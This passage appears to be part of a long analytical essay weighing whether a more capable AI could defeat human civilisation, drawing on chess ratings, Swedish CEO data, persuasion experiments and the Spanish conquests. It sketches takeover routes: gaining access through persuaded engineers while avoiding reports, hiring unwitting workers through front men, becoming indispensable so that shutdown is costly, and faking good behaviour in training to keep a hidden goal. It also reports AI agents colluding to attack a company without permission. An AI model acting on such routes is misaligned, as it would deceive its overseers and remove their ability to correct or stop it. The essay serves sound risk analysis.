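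The need for experiments is a different kind of obstacle, because thinking can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human knowledge came from millennia of observations and tests by billions of people, and that no AI could replace that work by computation alone. It also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many practical tasks contain uncertainty that skill can't remove, so even a very capable AI may do little better at them than human experts.

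Faster thought saves only the time that thinking takes. If researchers spend nine months of a year-long project thinking and three months waiting for measurements, instantaneous thought would shorten the project to three months. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would probably just be more frustrated about telescope time. But he points out that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, and infers that instruments don't usually limit their progress. This inference is weaker than it seems, because technicians also sleep and cell cultures keep growing at their own pace overnight.

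Better thinkers can also choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them, although the reduction may be modest. In the nexiom game, better choices would have spared successful adults only a few tests. Yudkowsky expects that once slow instruments became the main obstacle, researchers would put more money into faster ones.

Delays also limit how quickly AI could improve itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies a loop in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Some models of this loop predict that ability reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose each round doubles ability. If the rounds take twelve months, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If every round takes at least a month, ability can double at most twelve times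 a year.

That still multiplies ability by about 4,000 in a year. The delay prevents infinite growth, but the growth could still feel almost as sudden to the people living through it. Ord expects something to stop the process eventually, but says the plateau could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

These limits apply to humans too. The atmosphere is just as chaotic for human forecasters, and experiments take humans just as long. In a contest, the outcome depends on how the two sides compare. A general who can forecast storms ten days further ahead than the enemy may win without being anywhere near omniscient.

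### Ranking minds on one line

Ability can be "above the human level" only if minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such ranking is arbitrary. Their definition of intelligence resembles Legg and Hutter's, but they hold that there is no correct way to weight the many possible goals and environments.

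Suppose a person scores 5 at engineering and 5 at negotiation, while a machine scores 9 and 3. If both skills count equally, the machine has the higher average, 6 to 5. If negotiation counts for three-quarters of the total, the person does, 5 to 4.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. It may also make mistakes that no person would make, like image classifiers that can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle.

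This is a good objection to both readings of the animal evidence, since each treats species as points on a single line. It matters less for the question about power. A mind that is better at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, and Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in roughly this way, as outperforming large groups of human experts at virtually every task. If a mind is better at only some tasks, the weights depend on which tasks matter in a particular conflict. In a struggle over an electricity grid, for example, knowledge of the grid's software would count for far more than skill at chess.

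A machine with uneven abilities would also have weaknesses that people could exploit. If it planned brilliantly but trusted forged documents, a clerk could defeat it with a forgery. Its builders might cover the weakness by adding another program or a human assistant, provided they found it before an opponent did. How far ability could exceed the human level therefore has to be estimated separately for each field, and the weakest skill that a plan depends on may matter more than the machine's average ability.

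### Smart enough to go extinct?

Klotz doubts that general intelligence helps much in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion. When an asteroid killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food or to shelter in burrows and water. He also says general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that produces threats to the species that has it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He calls this an "existential risk paradox". He thinks even a well-aligned AI would have this problem too, because its power to change the world could exceed its ability to predict the results.

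The comparison of lifespans is unfair to humans because it compares whole groups of related species with a single species, and the human line of descent is as old as any other. The extinctions also happened before any animal could have deflected an asteroid or stored food for a dark winter. Klotz grants that a sufficiently advanced species might fare better and that his evidence is only suggestive.

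Klotz's paradox is harder to dismiss, but it concerns survival rather than power. Horseshoe crabs have outlasted the dinosaurs without ever deciding what happened to another species. Humans can endanger themselves because they can do so much, and the same could be true of an AI whose plans had effects it failed to foresee. An AI that took control from humanity and destroyed itself a thousand years later would be a failure by his measure, but it would still have taken control.

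## Whether greater ability would defeat a civilisation

An AI that tried to take control would face billions of people with governments, armies, factories and AI tools of their own. Step 4 of the second species argument is that being better at mapping goals to actions would let the AI prevail even against them.

### How a better planner wins

To outmanoeuvre an opponent, a planner considers what she could do, predicts how the opponent would reply to each option, and picks a plan that would still succeed after the reply. Suppose the guard from the switch panel now has two gates to watch and can stand at only one. A visitor who has noticed that he goes wherever he last saw someone can show herself at the east gate and then walk in through the west. If he tosses a coin each night to choose a gate, she can't predict him and gets in only half the time. But if she finds a drain he doesn't know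 about, she can get in wherever he stands. A better causal model helps her both to predict his replies and to find plans that work whatever he does.

Yudkowsky has long used chess to show that we can predict who will win such a contest without predicting how. Nobody can say which moves Stockfish will make against an amateur, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. Yet we can be almost certain that the amateur will lose. Chess players put numbers on this with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

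1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. The formula uses no information about openings or tactics.

So it is no refutation of step 4 that nobody can describe exactly how an AI would win. But chess ratings come from many earlier games under the same rules, and no AI has a record of contests against civilisations. Chess also leaves out much of what decides real conflicts:

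- *Hidden information.* Both chess players see every piece, which Mind Matters (2021) mentions in explaining why games are unusual. In a real conflict, an AI wouldn't know which of its actions people had noticed, and people might not know that there was a conflict at all.
- *Unequal resources.* Chess players start with the same pieces. A strong player can give up her queen and still beat a beginner, but Stockfish with only a king can't checkmate anyone.
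- *Open rules.* A chess player can't bribe the arbiter, recruit the opponent's bishops or unplug the computer. Outside chess, the better planner can look for moves that nobody has thought to forbid, and the weaker side can cut the power.
- *No second attempts.* The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. As Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, point out, a program can try a move in a game, see what happens and go back to the same position. Nobody can do that in the real world.

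### Clever people do not rule the world

If ability reliably brought power, we might expect the cleverest people to be in charge. Sweden has unusually good data on this, because for decades its military tested almost every man at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the results for 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The military measured each man's height and tested his reasoning, vocabulary, and spatial and technical skills. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated what the researchers call noncognitive ability, which includes initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

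The median chief executive of a large company had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive tests and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. For every large-company chief executive, more than 100 other managers had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, but the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that pay gap. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

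In his essay of 16 May 2026, Patel suggests that skill with abstract concepts may be even more weakly linked to extreme power than height is. The Swedish data are evidence against this, since cognitive ability counted about two and a half times as much as height in predicting who became a chief executive. They fit better with his view that power comes from authority and trust. Patel gives the example of Donald Trump, whose government hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

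Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts the common reply that people are too similar in ability for such comparisons to reveal much about AI. She notes that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. By the formula above, the better player would lose about one point in 100,000 games. Differences in human ability can therefore be overwhelming in a contest between two people with equal resources, but Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

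The contrast plausibly arises because a brilliant person still has only one body and 24 hours a day, and has to achieve most things through other people. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* separates what makes an individual powerful within a society from what makes the species powerful. Patel makes a similar distinction. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites a strong correlation between countries' average IQ and their success, which is weaker evidence because wealth and schooling can raise both.

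He expects AI-run companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody. So the Swedish data count against the idea that a single clever machine would soon be in charge, but they are little help in judging what a large population of such machines could do.

### Long plans and short ones

Barak and Edelman think AI's advantage will be largest in work that people can judge soon after it is done, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They expect it to be much smaller in strategy whose results take years to appear, because beyond some point in the future even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. As evidence, they cite another set of Swedish test scores. On a nine-point scale, doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, but chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament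 6.4 and mayors 6.2.

The scores show whom boards and voters choose, but those people may not be the best decision-makers. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would be unlikely to keep passing over better candidates. This argument is weaker for mayors, since voters may care more about whether a candidate shares their views than about the candidate's ability.

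Barak and Edelman compare two companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one that uses AI throughout. If an AI adviser can explain its strategy, for example selling a product at a loss to gain market share, the human chief executive can adopt it too. The all-AI company gains an advantage only from strategies that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works because of thousands of possible continuations. They believe such strategies are worth little in a world as unpredictable as ours.

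Barak and Edelman are probably right about plans of this kind, but an AI could also take control through a series of short steps, checking the situation after each one. It would then need the skills they expect it to have, such as engineering and hacking. The company with the human chief executive also depends on its AI staff being honest. A reply on the Alignment Forum to their essay *AI will change the world but won't take it over* describes how this could fail. An AI with a long-term goal of its own might do its assigned work well during training to prevent that goal from being changed.

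Barak and Edelman also doubt that developers can easily train AI for long plans. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an agent rewarded only at the end will get the reward in 37 per cent of attempts at a 100-step task, but in fewer than 1 per cent at a 500-step task. In 2022, they wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train agents that complete software tasks lasting many hours. This weakens their argument, although a strategy for taking over a country would take months or years.

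### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a second species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming rivals to humanity. In their view, people owe their power mainly to technology, so better AI also strengthens the people who use it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarises their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence: they don't accept that a more capable system is automatically a more powerful one. Much depends on what people allow it to do. If a bank lets an AI prepare payments but requires a clerk to approve them, a better AI will prepare better payments without gaining access to any more money. (It might, however, get better at misleading the clerk.)

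Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI for their most consequential work. Slow adoption would limit what an AI could reach, but it could also delay the use of AI for defence. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI with its patients may take just as long to let one repair its insecure computers.

Grace likewise argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI that paints would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in 2022. Agents may still have some advantages, since it may be impossible to build a tool with the same ability without making it an agent. An agent can also take the final goal into account at every step, and no time is lost passing questions between a person and a tool. Grace expects the lost time to matter most in brief, fast tasks.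 For example, having to reach for a calculator slows someone down when comparing prices in a shop, but doesn't make them worse at choosing a mortgage.

Chess offers a test of this argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone. According to Barak and Edelman, no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partners would no longer contribute anything. But a person with a copy of the best program can play whatever move it recommends and expect to score about half the points against that program. She keeps up only by giving up her own judgement, so her results depend on whether her program is as good as her opponent's and actually chooses moves to help her win.

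### Hands, factories and trust

An AI needs electricity, chips and cooling, and at present it depends on people to mine the metals, run the power stations and replace broken parts. It can't quickly end this dependence by designing new technology. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and that recruiting von Neumann didn't change that very much. Most of those people were building and running plants, so even much faster thinking would have left much of the work to do.

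Trust may be just as hard for an AI to gain. Nobody can yet verify what an AI values, so Grace expects some employers to prefer people using tools, even when an AI agent would do the job slightly better. An AI also has no vote, and the money it earns goes to its owner. If people keep it that way, a very able system could work for years without acquiring anything of its own.

However, human rulers also depend on other people's labour and obedience. Most dictators would fall if everyone stopped obeying at once, but they survive because each person has something to lose by refusing first. An AI with money or a human front man could hire workers who didn't know whom they were working for. People might also come to depend on the AI. Once it was running hospitals, banks and the electricity grid, shutting it down would hurt the people who wanted to stop it.

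The need for human labour is therefore a good argument against a takeover in which an AI destroys humanity before it has machines that can do the work. It is a much weaker argument against one in which the AI keeps people employed and gradually makes more of the decisions.

### Speed, copies and coordination

A chess beginner who could make two moves for each of the world champion's would win easily. An AI that can act, look at the result and act again before a committee has met would have a similar advantage. This would matter most in computer networks and financial markets, where actions take effect immediately, and least in anything that requires construction. Defenders can also respond automatically, as banks do when they block a card after a suspicious payment, but they have to decide in advance what counts as suspicious, and a good planner will look for what they missed.

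Copying would give an AI the numbers that a lone genius lacks. In an earlier essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel argued that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and overlook the collective advantages of minds that developers can copy and merge. He asked readers to imagine a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Grace accepts that numbers matter. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Where real AI systems would fall in the huge range between these depends largely on how many chips they could use. People own those chips and can also use them to run copies for defence.

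Humanity is also less united than one player's chess pieces. If one country turned off a dangerous but profitable system, its rivals might keep theirs running. Copies of one AI might cooperate much better than countries do, but systems from different developers could have conflicting goals. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many of them worked together without permission, but people discovered the attack within days.

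Grace compares AI systems to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet haven't taken control from humanity. One likely reason is that their employees can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. If a company were staffed entirely by copies of one AI, none of them would do these things unless the AI's builders had made it willing to.

### Persuasion

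An AI that could talk people into almost anything would not need a body, because people could act for it. Barak and Edelman were sceptical in 2022 that an AI could be so persuasive, remarking that being much cleverer than a dog doesn't help you much in getting it to give up a bone. There is now better evidence about people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

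In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved people, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further the AI moved them.

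| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing, and they could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

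The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the restrictions. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more in the time available. That is evidence that speed helps, but it doesn't show that the AI was better at anticipating how each person would react.

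In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and 7p more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donations are only weak evidence against this prediction, because a few pence is very little to give up.

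The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's persuasiveness may differ when the stakes are higher, and that it may be no more persuasive than persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

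Winning over many people is also harder if it must be done secretly. Suppose an AI asks 1,000 engineers for access that it shouldn't have, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of agreeing. It is 99 per cent likely to find at least one who will help. But if 5 per cent would report the request, it can expect about 50 reports. The AI would do better to ask for things that seem harmless, or to persuade openly, as a politician does.

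### The Spanish conquests

Small groups have sometimes defeated civilisations. In 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he conquered the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Both sides were human and had the same natural ability, so a civilisation can fall to a much smaller force that is no more intelligent.

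Steel, horses and guns gave the Spaniards an advantage in battle, but this wasn't enough to win the war in Mexico. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them. The survivors found refuge in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. When Cortés returned to attack Tenochtitlan in 1521, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies fought alongside him, greatly outnumbering his own men. By then, smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his brother when Pizarro arrived.

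Nobody planned the spread of disease, so its part in the victory is not evidence of the value of planning. The alliances are better evidence. Cortés learned who resented the Aztecs and offered them a way to act on it, although the Tlaxcalans had their own aims and were using him too. Pizarro could draw on Spanish experience in Mexico, where Cortés had also taken an emperor captive, while Atahualpa seems to have known nothing about it. Pizarro's advantage came as much from inherited knowledge as from reasoning.

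The famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and four of them survived. In southern Chile, the Mapuche took up horses, changed how they fought and destroyed the Spanish towns in their territory around 1600, then stayed independent for more than two centuries. Opponents with enough time to learn can remove much of an invader's advantage.

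Like Cortés, an AI could find human allies. These might be governments or companies that hoped to use it against their rivals. It would be immune to human diseases, but an epidemic that killed the people who ran its power stations would still harm it. It would be more exposed than the Spaniards in one respect, because its opponents would control the machines and electricity it depended on from the start.

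### When ability becomes power

Greater ability would be likely to give an AI power over humanity if all of the following were true:

- Its advantage covers every skill that its plan requires, including judging what people will do.
- It can complete the decisive steps, or make them very costly to undo, before people notice and agree on a response.
- It has a secure supply of electricity, chips and physical work, either because people keep providing them or because machines have replaced those people.
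- Its opponents have no AI of similar ability that they can trust.
- Enough people expect to gain from working with it that humanity doesn't act as a single opponent.

A strong position on one condition can partly compensate for a weak one on another. An AI with many human allies may not need to act as quickly, and one far more capable than any other system might manage with fewer chips. But planning cannot fully replace electricity or physical work. People also influence most of these conditions, because they decide what an AI can access, how quickly they could shut it down and whether they keep the skills to manage without it.
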